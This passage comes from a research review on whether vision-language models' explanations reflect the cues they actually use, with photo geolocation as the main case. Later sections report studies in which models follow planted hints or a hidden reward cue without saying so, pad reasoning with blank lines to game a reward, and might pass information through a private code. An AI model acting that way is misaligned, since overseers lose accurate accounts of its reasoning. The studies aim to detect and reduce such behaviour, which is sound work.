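GPT-5's visible reasoning also seems only loosely linked to its answers. When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high on Bilibili images with answers in words, its thinking score rose from 0.09 to 0.31, but its answer score rose only from 25.4% to 28.1%. On the YouTube images, the thinking score rose from 0.18 to 0.32 and the answers got worse. The summaries may have become more detailed without much change in how GPT-5 used the images.

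In another test, models were given some of the human clues in words along with the question. Answers generally improved with more clues, though GPT-4o's got worse. The models therefore often hadn't made full use of these clues on their own, even though every clue was visible in the images.

### GeoSkill's higher score

Yang and Deng (2026), in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, report an F1 of 60.3 on GeoRC for GeoSkill, a system that gives Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, a library of short written rules about which features suggest which places. The first 1,080 rules come from reasoning by champion GeoGuessr players. GPT-5.2 then adds, merges and removes rules after reviewing the system's successes and failures. For each photograph, the system retrieves seven candidate rules and orders them from broad regions to finer detail.

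The F1 of 60.3 doesn't seem to be on the same scale as the figure for the experts' agreement with one another, which is lower. Yang and Deng give GeoCLIP 48.9, more than any model in GeoRC's own results, although GeoCLIP matches images to coordinates and writes no explanations. They also say their score compares the rules that a system invokes with the experts' chains, which is not quite what GeoRC measures.

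Comparisons within the same study are safer. The same model scored 56.9 without rules, so the library added 3.4 points, while randomly chosen rules added 0.7. The library had a larger effect on the answers, raising the share of guesses within 200 km from 24.4% to 34.2%. The relevant rules evidently helped the model find the place, as the written clues did in EarthWhere.

A model with a library of champions' rules will tend to give reasons that sound like a champion's, even if it still guesses from an overall impression of the scene. Its F1 score, which Yang and Deng call a measure of "reasoning faithfulness", could therefore rise without its explanations becoming more faithful. If the library drew on the same expert chains that supplied the reference answers, a higher score would be even weaker evidence of faithfulness.

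### Whether agreement with experts shows faithfulness

A model's explanation could match an expert's because both relied on the same cues, or because the model chose the country first and then described the features people usually mention. GeoRC's prompt makes the second easier by asking for evidence "such as" lane markings, vegetation, soil and bollards. Models like GPT-5 also generate hidden reasoning before they reply, so the graded reasoning chain may be a new account written after the country was chosen.

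Disagreement with the experts is also weak evidence against a model. The experts placed at least 90% of the scenes in the right country, yet their chains scored only 56.7 for agreement with one another. A scene usually contains more evidence than anyone needs, so two people can choose different parts of it. Talreja and colleagues consider it possible, though unlikely, that two chains with no points in common could both be true and lead to the same country.

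Models may also use cues that no expert would list. A network trained on many images could learn slight differences in colour between cameras, or statistical patterns in the texture of a road. If it reported such a cue accurately, GeoRC's judge would give it little or no credit.

The experts' own lists may be incomplete for a similar reason. Casapu describes checking roads and poles first, then vegetation and architecture. But Hays points out in his lecture that experts often recognise a place too quickly to have reasoned through the clues step by step, and that the chains of reasoning they give may also be rationalisations. He calls the models' explanations "rationalizations, not introspection", but thinks they could still be useful if they pointed to real evidence.

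Radiologists provide better evidence that experts can perceive more than they can list. According to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, they can distinguish normal from abnormal mammograms above chance after seeing them for half a second. They can do so even when the image shows the opposite breast or was taken before the abnormality became visible. Untrained people perform at chance, even with unlimited time. A radiologist looking at the healthy breast has no lesion to point to, so an honest list of findings might leave out what prompted the judgement. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, one of the researchers, a practising radiologist, reports sometimes having a nagging feeling that something is wrong, then going back and finding an abnormality.

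GeoRC's expert chains are therefore a good standard for judging whether an explanation points to useful evidence, but they don't fully record how the experts themselves made their guesses. Casapu told Georgia Tech that writing down his reasons helped him see why he guesses as he does, and that he has practised more methodically since.

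## Whether the visual cues a model names cause its answer

A model may give the same sensible reasons as an expert without having relied on them. Researchers can test this by changing a cue in the picture and asking the question again. This is harder than testing a planted hint, which they can leave out of the question. A shop sign or a patch of soil appears among many other cues, and editing it may disturb some of them.

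### Turning an explanation into edits

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated the test in four stages:

1. A vision-language model answers a question about a picture, then explains its answer in the same conversation.
2. A language model picks out the visual cues that the explanation cites and writes an instruction for changing each one.
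3. An image editor makes the change and tries to leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. The vision-language model answers and explains again from the edited picture, and a language model judges the new replies.

For example, a model might call a man a doctor and cite the stethoscope around his neck. The editor would replace the stethoscope with large red headphones. If the model still answered "doctor" and cited a stethoscope, it would fail the test.

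The judge makes two checks, each scored 0 or 1. The prediction change score (PCS) is 1 if the new answer fits the edit. The concept consistency score (NCC) is 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit. An explanation that cites k cues gets the average of their products:

CCS = (1/k) × Σ ( PCSᵢ × NCCᵢ )

If an explanation cites three cues and the model passes both checks for one, only the answer check for another, and neither for the third, the explanation scores 1/3.

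The table gives average scores on 120 pictures, with questions that also require general knowledge.

| Model | Answer fits the edit (PCS) | Explanation fits the edit (NCC) | Consistency score (CCS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

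Even the best model failed at least one check about a third of the time. But the scores depend heavily on which language model extracts the cues and judges the replies. With the same image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did both tasks and 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did them. That difference is as large as the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the table.

The judge also reads the editing instruction without seeing the edited picture. If the editor failed to remove the stethoscope, a model that correctly reported it would fail the test. The method also can't test cues that the model uses but doesn't state, or details that the model invents, since an invented detail isn't in the picture to be edited out. Talreja and colleagues found that models sometimes invent details.

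Only the answer check directly tests what caused the answer. A model could recognise a scene from its overall look and then accurately describe the details in the image. Its explanation would change with every edit, even though none of the details it described had affected its answer.

### What a pass or a changed answer shows

The same group fixed some of these problems in a larger study, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026). Software now locates the object and compares the original picture with the edited one. It accepts only edits that change more than 10% of the target region and less than 30% of the rest of the picture. The second limit still allows large changes to the background. On 300 pictures of everyday scenes, traffic and spatial arrangements, Gemini 2.5 Flash again did best, with 0.60. The other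 five models scored between 0.44 and 0.57.

In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited strings. It had either misread the picture or described what rackets usually look like.

The larger study also changed what counts as a pass. In the 2025 version, a model had to change its output whenever the editor altered a decisive cue. In the 2026 version, the model can keep its answer if the remaining evidence supports it, as long as it stops citing the removed cue. For example, it can still answer "car" after the headlights are removed, because the tyres and windscreen remain.

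This is fairer to the models, but it makes a pass less informative. The judge decides whether the scene still supports the answer, which is weak evidence about whether the model had relied on the headlights. A model that had ignored them would pass if it answered "car" again and cited the tyres. Ding and colleagues accept this limit and treat a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, but a pass as showing only that the test found no inconsistency.

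A changed answer can also mislead, because some models change their answers about as often when the edit is irrelevant. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, masked parts of video frames from just before road accidents and asked small driving models whether to stop, slow down or carry on. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when they masked the object that caused the accident, 45.7% when they masked an irrelevant object, and 45.8% when they masked a random piece of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the object that caused the accident was masked.

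Without the other two conditions, the first figure, 45.7%, would have looked like evidence that the model relied on the cause of the accident. A test of named cues therefore also needs to make edits of similar size to details the model did not name, for comparison. The 2025 test by Ding and colleagues did not include such edits.

### Hiding and adding location cues

The closest thing to such a test for photo locations comes from privacy research. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, built a tool that edits a photograph so that models can't tell where it was taken. The tool asks o3 to list the visible evidence of location, selects one cue and edits that part of the picture. Xu and colleagues then had o3 locate the edited photographs. Although o3 dates from April 2025, it is still a reasonable choice because its median error on Goedecke's 200 photographs, with a plain request, was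 about half that of GPT-5.4 (163 km) or GPT-5.5 (157 km).

The table gives o3's accuracy on 172 photographs of the kind people post on social media.

| Change to the photograph | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% |
| Selected cue covered with a white patch | 95.5% | 25.4% |
| Selected cue removed and the gap filled in | 95.6% | 22.1% |
| Selected cue replaced with a vaguer or misleading one | 75.9% | 15.4% |
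| Misleading cue added | 71.4% | 13.2% |

Covering the cue lowered the number of cities o3 got right by about six. That drop could easily be chance, since adding random noise to the whole picture raised the number by about seven. Removing the cue lowered it by about eleven. So o3 usually did not need the selected cue to find the city.

Adding a misleading cue had a much larger effect, which shows that o3 readily follows such cues. But the added cue was not in the original photograph, so its effect can't show which of the original cues o3 had used.

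One example shows both effects. A model placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, and its explanation started from the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci shopfronts. It still answered Columbus after the editor removed the Tiffany shopfront. When the editor instead added a plaque mentioning José Martí, the model changed its guess to Coral Gables, Florida. Xu and colleagues think that models give more weight to the remaining cues when a strong one disappears. The example fits that explanation, but it also fits the possibility that the model never needed the Tiffany shopfront.

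Another of their comparisons appears to show that o3 knows which cues matter. When the tool edited the top-ranked cue, o3 found the right city in 9.4% of photographs. The figure was 16.3% for a randomly chosen cue and 20.6% for the lowest-ranked one. But the ranking depends mostly on size:

rank score = 0.8 × (1 − area) + 0.2 × relevance

Area is the share of the picture that the cue covers, and relevance is o3's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the cue helps identify the location. If a shopfront covers 30% of a picture and o3 gives it the highest relevance, 1, its score is 0.76. A sticker that covers 1% and has a relevance of 0.1 scores 0.81, so the tool would edit the sticker.

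The test therefore mainly compares small cues with large ones. For each cue, the tool also tried removing it, replacing it and adding something misleading, then kept whichever version moved o3's guess furthest, so the 9.4% doesn't isolate the effect of losing the top cue. A cleaner test would rank cues by relevance alone, only remove them, and compare the result with removing random regions of the same size.

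Even the relevance score is not quite a report by o3 on itself, because the prompt asks for evidence that could support a location, not for what led o3 to a particular guess. The edited pictures also misled models that had no part in choosing the edits. City accuracy fell from 32.2% to 9.5% for GPT-5 and from 44.6% to 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about as sharply as for o3. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, these similar drops give no reason to think that o3 had special knowledge of its own cues. Its list seems to name things that would help anyone locate the photograph.

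### When either of two cues is enough

If removing a cue doesn't change the model's answer, the model may have ignored the cue, or another cue may have been enough. Suppose a photograph shows a car with a Kenyan number plate and a sign that mentions Nairobi. The table gives invented probabilities that a model answers "Kenya".

| Cues left in the photograph | Probability of "Kenya" |
|---|---|
| Sign and plate | 0.98 |
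| Sign only | 0.95 |
| Plate only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Removing the sign lowers the probability by 0.04, and removing the plate lowers it by 0.03. An experimenter who tried only these two edits would conclude that neither cue mattered. Removing both lowers it by 0.78. An interaction score captures the overlap:

interaction = v(both) − v(sign) − v(plate) + v(neither)

interaction = 0.98 − 0.95 − 0.94 + 0.20 = −0.71

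Here v is the probability of "Kenya" with those cues left in. A negative score means the cues duplicate each other, and a positive one means they have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Shapley values would divide the 0.78 almost evenly, with 0.395 for the sign and 0.385 for the plate. These values come from the model's own answers, whereas EarthWhere calculates its Shapley values from a judge's estimates.

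A cue is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if it supports the answer without the other cues. In the Kenyan photograph, either cue is sufficient, so neither is necessary. In other photographs, the model may need both cues. A sign in Portuguese and traffic that keeps left each fit several countries, but together they point strongly to Mozambique. A model that writes "because of the sign" could mean that the sign was necessary or that it was sufficient, so a fair test has to try both removing the sign and keeping it while removing most of the other cues.

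Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, using a network that sorts street photographs by country (France, India or Japan). They used standard methods to find the regions that seemed to influence its output most, such as vehicles and road markings, then covered either those regions or everything else. Covering those regions reduced accuracy more than covering random regions of similar size, and keeping only those regions preserved more accuracy than keeping only random ones. The network doesn't write explanations, so these results don't show whether a model can report its cues, but researchers could run the same tests on regions that a vision-language model names.

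*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that the problem affects every method that changes one possible cause at a time. The paper is about components inside networks, but the argument also applies to cues. Only testing every combination guarantees finding all the causes, and ten cues have 1,024 combinations. Testing just the pairs would take 45 double edits, and each further edit makes a photograph look less natural. The 2026 study by Ding and colleagues tests a few combinations by making a second edit on top of the first, but it doesn't make all four versions of the picture needed to calculate an interaction.

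Editing the cues in combination can show that the number plate would have been enough, but not whether the model used it while the sign was there. The model may read the plate only when it finds no legible sign. The plate would then be a backup that played no part in the original answer, a situation known as preemption, and the four probabilities in the table could be exactly the same. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether this happened.

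*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured how well testing cues in combination recovers a known rule. The researchers added invented words to the training data of models that sort requests by intent. One word determined a label by itself, either of two words was enough for another label, and a third label required two words together. The expected pattern of effects appeared in every test item with interchangeable words, but in only 35–38% of items with a single decisive word and 3–6% of items that needed both words. The models had evidently learned rules that fitted the training data but differed in form from the intended ones. Testing combinations therefore seems most dependable for redundant cues, which single edits miss.

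### A stated location beside the photograph

Researchers can also leave the photograph alone and change what the user says about it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, added the sentence "I took this photo near X", in which X was a real place between 0.5 and 6 km from the camera. The hint was true but imprecise, as users' remarks often are. Five models saw photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities, each with several different hints. Since the picture stayed the same, the researchers could measure how the answers moved with the hint:

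log₁₀(error) = a + β × (distance to the hinted place)

Both distances are in kilometres. β would be 0 if the models ignored the hint and about 0.176 if they always answered with the hinted place. β was 0.082, so moving the hint from 0.5 km to 6 km away made the typical error 2.8 times as large.

The models named the hinted place in about a quarter of their answers, almost as often when it was 3–6 km from the camera (24.6%) as when it was within 1.5 km (27.4%). At sites where the pictures contained few clues to the location, the median answer was about as far from the camera as the hint was, except with the most distant hints, where it was slightly closer. At the other sites, the models relied more on the picture. A nearby hint often helped, particularly the weaker models, but at sites with informative pictures it lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

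The study doesn't show whether the models acknowledge this influence in their explanations. Every answer included a list of clues, but the prompt told the models to list only things they could see in the image. A model that copied the user's hint and followed this instruction would give only visual reasons. Its explanation would be misleading, but partly because of the prompt. To test whether models acknowledge the hint, Zhang and Wang would have had to ask for everything that influenced the answer, including the user's remark. Studies of planted hints suggest that models would still leave the remark out some of the time.

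One of their experiments does show that models can list visual evidence without relying any less on the hint. They told three of the models to describe the infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain before answering, and the models did so almost every time. At sites with uninformative pictures, the models named the hinted place in 22.1% of answers both with and without this checklist.

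In a larger comparison with all five models, a warning that the user might be wrong reduced the rate at such sites from 29.4% to 21.0%. The models could therefore discount the hint when warned, but listing what they saw did not lead them to do so, which means an answer can come with a full list of visual evidence and still depend largely on what the user said.

The models did use the photographs. In another task, they had to say whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. They accepted 37.7% of false claims with the real photograph, 5.0% when the researchers swapped in one from another continent, and none with a plain grey image. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, accepting 18.1% of claims with the photograph from another continent. Because the researchers replaced the whole picture, the test shows that something in it affects the answer but doesn't identify which cue.

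### Location information inside the network

Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, looked for location in the internal vectors of several open models. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict a photograph's latitude and longitude, and scored it by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

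A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average location every time. The best scores for photographs of streets and landmarks were about 0.8, while the probes could predict little about location from close-ups of objects. Even high scores allowed large errors, and for five of the better models, the probes' median error on landmarks was around 1,000 km.

When the researchers didn't ask about location, the location information stopped improving partway through the vision-language models, and in Gemma 3 it faded until the score became negative. When they asked for the coordinates, the information lasted into the later layers, and the score for landmarks in Qwen2.5-VL rose to 0.88. The question therefore affects how much location information the later layers hold, much as a question about line width brought a number into Claude's J-space.

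These probes read the model's possible answer, the location, and not the cues that led to it. A high score at some layer can't show whether soil or road markings contributed, or whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

Locatelli and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B by swapping part of a vector between photographs of two landmarks. They compared swapping the numbers that had been most useful to the probe with swapping random ones. The table gives results for 208 pairs.

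| Share of the vector swapped | New location named (probe's numbers) | New location named (random numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 60% | 78% | 41% |
| 90% | 97% | 97% |

Swapping the probe's top 50% or 60% of the numbers had more effect than swapping the same share at random, which is some evidence that the model uses the probe's numbers. But the probe reached 90% of its best score with only the top 10%, and swapping that 10% never changed the location the model named. The swap changed only the last token's vector at an early layer, so later layers may have gotten the location from the image again.

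The larger swaps were not very specific either. The model rarely kept the landmark's name and changed only its location, as in "Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy". At 60%, it did this in 11% of pairs, compared with 6% for random numbers. Usually, the swap seems to have replaced much of the scene or garbled the text.

Random numbers may also be too weak a comparison, as *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows. Eftekharizadeh added a remark to text questions saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models drew on the remark when explaining their answers afterwards. In the strongest case, a probe recovered which option the remark had named with an R² of 0.95. Changing the vectors along the probe's direction affected the explanation stage more than changing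 them along a random direction did.

But a direction from the same procedure with scrambled labels, which contained no information about the remark, produced 61–76% of the same effect. The relevant quantity is the difference:

specific effect = effect of the real direction − effect of the scrambled-label direction

On this measure, most of the apparent effect did not depend on which option the remark named. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the use of the cue is "not established", because the models might have used it in a way the experiment didn't test. The equivalent check for location would be to train a second probe on shuffled coordinates and swap the numbers it selects.

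A cue is also hard to locate in the network. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing, which usually means damaging the input and then restoring internal vectors to see which ones bring the answer back. The image vectors that most influenced an answer were often outside the region containing the object in question. Disabling only the vectors at a road sign's position might therefore leave information about the sign elsewhere. Editing the photograph avoids this problem, because the network never receives the sign.

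### o3's advice on its own mistakes

Piper built her long prompt partly from o3's own advice, so Goedecke's comparison of it with a plain prompt also tests self-diagnosis. The long prompt had a higher median error (102 km compared with 83 km) and a higher mean error (482 km compared with 441 km), and fewer of its 200 guesses were within 100 km of the right place (99 compared with 109).

He ran each prompt once on each photograph and reports no margins of error, so the results don't establish that the long prompt made o3 worse, but they do make a large improvement unlikely. Many people who tried the prompt were impressed, but o3 was already good at the task, so they could easily have credited the prompt for guesses that reflected o3's existing ability.

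Goedecke explains this by saying that models "will happily make up stories for you about their own reasoning processes". He adds that they nearly always say yes when a user asks whether a change to the prompt helped. His results are a good reason not to trust a model's answer to that question. They are weaker evidence that o3 misidentified the causes of its mistakes, since even an accurate diagnosis can be hard to act on. The prompt also contained much besides o3's advice, so a harmful instruction could have cancelled out a useful one.

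Editing the photograph would directly test a model's explanation of its mistake. Suppose o3 places a Brazilian street in Portugal and, when told the correct location, names the roof tiles as the cause of its error. An experimenter could change the tiles in the original photograph, ask o3 for the location several times in new conversations, and do the same after changing details that o3 had not named. If the guess moved away from Portugal only when the tiles changed, o3's explanation of that mistake would have been right, even if its advice didn't improve its guesses for other photographs.

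## Training and tools that bring unstated cues into words

To get better explanations of the cues a model uses, researchers can train it to state more of them, or leave it unchanged and build a separate tool that translates its internal vectors into text. Editing a photograph can show that an explanation is wrong, but it doesn't improve later explanations.

### Training a model to admit that it followed a hint

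Miles Turpin's 2023 paper introduced the planted-hint test. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that rarely acknowledged hints, to do better on that test. They call their method verbalisation fine-tuning.

The researchers first asked the model questions with and without a hint, and collected the cases in which it switched to the hinted option without acknowledging the hint. For each case, Claude 4 Sonnet took the reasoning the model had written without the hint and edited it as little as possible so that it ended at the hinted option and gave the hint as the reason. One question concerned a state law against buying from companies that did business with Cuba. Without the hint, the model had reasoned to option C. The edited version ended at B, and the reason given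 was that an earlier response had pointed to B.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on these edited texts, along with examples in which the hint had no effect and the reasoning did not mention it. They used only two kinds of hint in this stage and kept five others, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key, for testing.

Next came reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. In 90% of the questions, a hint pointed to a wrong option, and the model earned the reward by choosing that option. This imitates reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring. The main measure was how often the model followed a hint without saying so:

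undetected rate = (1 − mention rate) × share of answers that follow the hint

The table gives averages for the five kinds of hint that the first stage left out.

| First stage of training | Mention rate before reinforcement | Mention rate after | Undetected rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Learning to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Learning to admit hints | 43% | 94% | 6% |

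All three models followed the hints at least 99% of the time by the end, so they differed only in how often their reasoning mentioned this. Turpin and colleagues had expected reinforcement to widen this difference. Reinforcement strengthens whatever reasoning precedes a rewarded answer, so a model that mentions hints fairly often will learn to follow them openly, while one that hardly ever does will learn to follow them silently.

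Before reinforcement, training the model to ignore hints cut the undetected rate from 9% to 2.5%, while training it to admit them cut the rate to 6%. Training it to admit hints worked better once a flawed reward encouraged following them. This training also helped with hints that the reinforcement stage had not rewarded. In a separate run that left out three kinds of hint, the undetected rate for those three was 15%, compared with 63% for a model that had not first been trained to admit hints.

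### More mentions without more truth

A model can get a high mention rate by claiming in every answer that it followed the hint. The planted-hint method counts only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so it would not notice. Researchers also need the specificity, which is the share of unaffected answers in which the model rightly claims no influence. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

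balanced accuracy = (mention rate + specificity) / 2

In this invented example, two models each answer 1,000 questions with hints, and the hint changes the answer to 200 of them.

| | Selective model | Indiscriminate model |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions among the 200 changed answers | 120 | 190 |
| Mentions among the 800 unchanged answers | 40 | 760 |
| Mention rate | 60% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 5% |
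| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 50% |

The indiscriminate model scores better on the usual measure, but its mentions of the hint don't show whether it followed the hint, because it claims to have done so 95% of the time either way.

After the first stage of training, the model that Turpin and colleagues had taught to admit hints had 97% specificity and 68% balanced accuracy on the new hints, so its mentions depended to some extent on whether the hint had mattered. Balanced accuracy rose to 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model began to mention the hint almost every time. By then nearly all its answers followed the hint, so these mentions were nearly always correct. The researchers suspect that a more realistic mix of questions would prevent this.

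The mentions also became less useful. After the first stage, many gave both the hinted answer and the one the evidence favoured. After reinforcement, most resembled "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." The first stage also led the model to use similar language when there was no hint. In one such answer, it said it was biased towards the first options, which could be an invention or a real bias it had never mentioned before.

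Mentioning a hint may also cause the model to follow it, because the mention comes before the answer and becomes input to later forward passes. Llama followed hints slightly more often after learning to admit using them. An admission can therefore be accurate even if the model had detected no influence when it began to write.

Models often find shortcuts to earning a reward. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), researchers trained vision-language models to explain how they read charts. When the researchers rewarded longer reasoning, the models sometimes padded it with blank lines. The researchers solved this by giving half the reward at 100 tokens and none for long runs of blank lines. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes the same remedy. Blank lines are easy to detect, but a statement such as "The red soil suggested Kenya" reads the same whether or not the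 model actually used that cue.

Some of the tests in earlier sections would miss false mentions of this kind. A model that lists more of the usual cues could even agree better with expert explanations, because it will match more of an expert's points, much as a library of champions' rules raised GeoSkill's score. Other tests would catch the false mentions. If the model has learned random decision weights, researchers can compare the weights it states with the weights implied by its choices, and a model that calls every attribute important will do badly. With photographs, they can edit the cues the model named and those it didn't, and compare the effects. They can also apply Nisbett and Wilson's standard, with a second model as the outside observer.

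### Training a model to predict how its answer would change

False mentions should be less of a problem if training rewards correct claims about a cue's influence rather than mentions of the cue. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change if a cue were absent. They determined the correct description by running the original model with and without the cue.

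Such training tends to change the model's ordinary answers too, so the researchers added a penalty for that:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift in the ordinary answers

A larger λ keeps the model's behaviour closer to the original. The penalty reduced the drift but did not stop it, so some of the explanations used in training became out of date.

Suppose the original model answers A when a hint suggests A, and B without the hint. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change its answer to B. After training, it answers B in both cases, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change its answer. A model that had only learned to imitate the training explanations should still give the old explanation.

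On test questions where the model's original and current behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation mostly fitted the current behaviour. It did so 79% of the time when the cue was a hint, 82% when the model judged people's conduct in stories framed in the first or third person, and 63% when it decided whether to refuse a request from a user with a stated role. The researchers never gave it an explanation derived from its new behaviour, so it can't have copied these from the training data. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a link between report and behaviour than a high score on the original explanations would be.

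Guo and colleagues report ruling out the possibility that the new behaviour was simply easier for anyone to predict. The effect also depended on the penalty. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own, as one would expect from imitation.

The researchers then looked for the link inside the network. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changed the model's answer to only one of the two. They swapped internal vectors between the questions, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the answer and how far it moved the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because both tasks begin with the same text, so the difference between the two figures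 is more informative than the 0.89. Gurnee and colleagues did not run a comparable test on Claude's line breaks.

The training explanations did not have to be perfect. In one experiment, the researchers kept updating them to match the current model but made a fixed share wrong at random. The effect appeared when at least 70% were right, but at 60% the model's own explanations became poor by any standard. The effect also appeared with explanations from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, though the accuracy of the model's self-explanations fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's errors were not random, which may be why the effect appeared despite more of them.

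In another experiment, Qwen learned to answer nonsense questions about fictitious subjects while it learned to explain its answers to ordinary questions. Although it was never taught to explain its nonsense answers, it correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect them in 90.5% of cases. On nonsense questions it had never seen, it was correct in 79.8% of cases. A version of the model that had not learned the nonsense answers did no better than chance.

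These models have about 8 billion parameters, and each learned to explain only one type of cue. The question also named the cue. A model could succeed by silently answering without the hint and comparing the two answers, much as Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict their own behavior by simulating it. The resulting report would be true and useful, but the method doesn't help find a cue that nobody has thought to ask about.

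### Training a report and changing the behaviour

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that training can make a model's description of itself accurate by changing either the description or the behaviour to match the other. Guo and colleagues aimed to change the description, using a penalty that kept the behaviour roughly unchanged.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the J-space, describes a technique that works in the second direction, called counterfactual reflection training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state relevant ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train it to act on these principles, but its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it.

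They predicted this from their theory that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. If that is right, changing what the model would say should change how it reasons. After the training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space in these situations, and removing them undid most of the improvement. The new behaviour therefore seems to have depended on the same representations as the new reports. If removing "honest" also makes an untrained model behave worse, however, the effect would be less specific to the training.

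This makes it more plausible that a model's reports are connected to the cues it uses, but it also complicates efforts to improve those reports. If developers train a model to say that it is considering the soil whenever someone interrupts it during a location guess, the model might start giving soil more weight. Its statement would then be true, although it would have been false of the model the developers set out to explain. A test of the trained model has to compare its reports with its behaviour after the training, not before.

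The technique may also have little effect on cues that a model uses outside the J-space. Ethical principles are easy to put into words, but the information that sets Claude's line breaks is not in the J-space while Claude is writing. Training Claude to talk about line width might therefore not change its line breaks.

### Decoders that turn vectors into sentences

A separate tool leaves the model unchanged. The Jacobian lens lists single words, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds intermediate steps more reliably. Other tools write whole sentences. Some are trained to answer questions about a vector when researchers already know the answers, for example because the fact was in the prompt, so their training is limited to facts that researchers can check.

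Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. Their method, which they tried on several of Anthropic's Claude models, uses two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, receives a vector and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original vector h and the rebuilt one:

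loss = average of ‖ h − R( V(h) ) ‖²

The researchers report this as the share of variance explained, the same measure as the R² of the location probes. They first train both copies on another model's summaries of the text that produced each vector. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require the description to be true, or even to make sense. The two copies could have developed a private code in which the order of the points or the choice of synonyms carried the information. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

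They also tested whether the descriptions contained facts they could expect a vector to hold. Results on this test improved with training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

A decoder helped researchers find a cue during the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. For one such message, the decoder's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The message contained the word "vodka", but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

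Like a probe, a decoder shows what a vector contains, not what the model does with it. To test whether the model uses the content, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, had the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's own vector. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a line in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the vector had less effect. Eftekharizadeh's results suggest that a random direction is a weak comparison, but the model also always gave an odd number when the prompt lacked the line about rewards, which is separate evidence that the line affected its answers.

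### How decoders invent content

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The loss helps explain this, because a wrong but related title still indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history, so it can bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original. Deleting false statements related to the text's topic harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. False statements about the text were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning.

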